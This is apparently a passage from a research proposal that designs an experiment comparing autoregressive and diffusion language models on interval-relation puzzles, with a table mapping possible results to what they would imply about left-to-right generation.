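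Each data point should rest on about 1,000 puzzles, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Puzzles that a model can solve from one easy path need separate scores, because an average would hide large differences in accuracy. On puzzles with two paths of nine facts, a fine-tuned Qwen model got every answer right when the relation was "meets" or "starts" and none right when it was "before" or "after".

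The models should do two versions of the task. In one, they give a single relation. In the other, they give the relation between every pair of intervals, in networks where the facts determine every relation, so that the order of writing can matter. In both versions, they should answer directly in some trials and write out their working first in others, with the same token limit for each model. Training them to write out their working would require worked solutions in the training data. Because diffusion uses more computation per answer, the researchers should also compare the models at equal inference computation, for example by letting the autoregressive models write more working.

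| Result on puzzles larger than those in training | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Both autoregressive models fail, even with working. The diffusion model succeeds, but fails when forced to write left to right. | Left-to-right writing is the cause, which supports the claim. |
| The ordinary autoregressive model fails, but the one with multi-token prediction succeeds. | The training objective is the cause, which refutes the strong version. |
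| The autoregressive models fail when they answer directly but succeed with working. | They had too little computation before the answer, which also refutes the strong version. |
| All the models fail at about the same size. | The cause is something they share, such as the data, the size or the transformer itself. |

A single autoregressive model that stayed accurate on puzzles far larger than those it was trained on would refute the strong version, however the diffusion models performed. The result in the first row would strongly support the strong version but not prove it, because another way of training might still work. Before accepting it, researchers should at least train both kinds of model further with reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, since developers used that method to produce today's best autoregressive reasoning models.
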